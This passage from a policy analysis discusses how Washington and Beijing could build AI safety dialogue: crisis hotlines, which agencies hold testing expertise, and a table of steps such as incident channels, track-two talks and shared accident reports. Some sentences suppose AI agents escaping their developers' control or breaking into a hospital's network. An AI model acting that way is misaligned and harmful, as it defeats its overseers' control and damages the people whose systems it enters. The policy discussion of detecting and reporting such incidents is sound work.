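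Beijing may ignore a call because nobody has permission to speak before the leadership decides on a position, or it may withhold contact as a punishment. Chinese strategists argue that crisis lines encourage more American patrols near China's coast by making them safer. An AI channel might avoid this last problem, because China has no reason to want American AI agents to escape without being told.

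Some calls between the two countries have worked. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to say that the United States was not about to attack, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. Trump later called this treason. An American official who warns Beijing about an escaped AI agent could face the same accusation, unless a hawk whom the president trusts has approved the procedure first.

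The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a better record. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American planes heading toward the fighting were going to help a damaged US ship. Soviet forces could see the planes for themselves, so the explanation was easy to check. Staff at both ends also exchanged test messages every day. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing develop a habit of talking too. Regular drills on the AI channel would cost little and show whether anyone answers on nights and weekends.

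### Who has the knowledge, and who has the authority?

Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may hold the dialogue back as much as distrust does. In both governments, the people who know how to test advanced models lack authority.

The best American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and the leading labs voluntarily let it test their models. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test results.

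Several other American agencies could claim a role. The National Security Agency has the most expertise in hacking but would be an awkward choice to open talks with Beijing. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024. Bessent has the president's trust and leads the talks, but his small Treasury staff has to coordinate all these agencies.

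China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. The foreign ministry can attend talks but cannot give orders to the internet regulator, the security services or the army. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, helps oversee the regulator and can get a warning to Xi quickly, but he may never meet an American negotiator.

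Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on their reliance on generalist diplomats. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Jake Sullivan says the incoming Trump team was not very interested. Technical staff might have maintained some contacts between administrations, but they could not have made a new president want the talks.

Above all, each government needs to name technical counterparts and give them a way to reach Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Asia Society expects this to take at least a year or two. It suggests that the use of AI to make biological or nuclear weapons may be the easiest subject to discuss, since neither government wants that ability to spread. CAISI's officials have had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers so far. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University also wants working teams to follow up on what the presidents agreed, according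 to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### What each step offers a hawk

Hawks can support talks without expecting friendship. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, expects future dealings with Beijing to focus on managing tensions, testing commitments and limiting risks. Each step below would serve at least one of those purposes.

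| Step | Cost to an insincere government | Hawkish objection it answers | Objection it leaves | How a hawk could help it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Almost none until it must report its own failure | Talks would slow American AI | Beijing may not answer | Approve the rules for alerts in advance and defend officials who use them |
| Exchange of testing methods | Low | Talks require trust | China may learn more than it shares | Have security agencies decide what to share |
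| Human role in military decisions | None as a statement, more with a detailed list | Washington would give up its AI lead | Nobody can check compliance | Get the Pentagon to write the list |
| Track two talks | Almost none | Talks bind the government | China could send spies | Take part after leaving office, and brief serving officials |
| Published evaluations | Higher if outsiders can repeat the tests | Beijing's claims are untestable | Secret models stay secret | Ask for publication on both sides |
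| Shared incident reports | High if nobody else knew of the accident | Beijing hides its failures | Reports expose American weaknesses | Stand by the system after the first embarrassing report |
| Safety talks separate from chips | Loss of a bargaining tool | Talks lead to concessions on chips | China may catch up anyway | Keep the controls and vouch for the talks |

Track two talks can continue when governments fall out. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences discussed how to monitor nuclear tests years before their governments agreed on a ban. In AI, the research group Concordia AI is the most active link between Chinese and Western safety researchers, according to Asia Society. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, has signed joint statements with Western colleagues on limits that AI should not cross.

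US officials reasonably suspect that China sends spies to these meetings, since Beijing has good reason to collect what it can. Organizers can limit the risk by excluding unpublished technical work and telling both governments who is coming. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called talking "self-preservation" for the United States and mentioned learning how to exploit China's weaknesses. Her argument may persuade American hawks, but it also gives hardliners in Beijing a reason to keep their best experts at home.

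Published evaluations would be more informative because outsiders can repeat some of them. Americans can download an open-weight Chinese model and check its developer's results without the Chinese government's permission. Chinese researchers can't check closed American models this way. They argue that a proper safety assessment requires access, but US officials can easily see that argument as an attempt to get American technology. Supervised testing, in which visitors send questions to a model but never see its code, could help with both the lack of access and the suspicion.

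Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin on November 24 that the dialogue should next consider what developers must do before they release a system. This would go beyond sharing information, because governments would have to impose duties on their own companies. Such duties would be harder for an insincere government to accept, but Trump's dislike of international regulation makes them unlikely soon. Kyle Chan expects cooperation to begin with sharing technical information that isn't sensitive.

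Accident reports could reveal more about a government's sincerity than anything else on the list. If China reported that one of its AI agents had broken into a hospital's network without anyone outside noticing, Americans would learn that Beijing was willing to embarrass itself. A similar American report would show the Chinese the same about Washington. Disclosing only accidents already in the newspapers would reveal little about a government's sincerity. Reports could describe how an agent escaped and how engineers stopped it, while leaving out the flaws it used until somebody had fixed them.

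Keeping safety separate from chips will be difficult because the same people handle both. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump in Shenzhen days after their departments helped draft the November chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing is unlikely to see them as neutral on chips, though their record should reassure Americans who fear concessions.

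The governments could at least promise to keep the incident channel open whatever happens to trade. Beijing would be giving up a tactic, because it has often refused to talk as a way to apply pressure. The next chip dispute would test the promise. On December 4 China's foreign ministry accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Beijing has also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack, and Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, so officials from both countries could compare how they decide that a model is too dangerous to export, without discussing chips.
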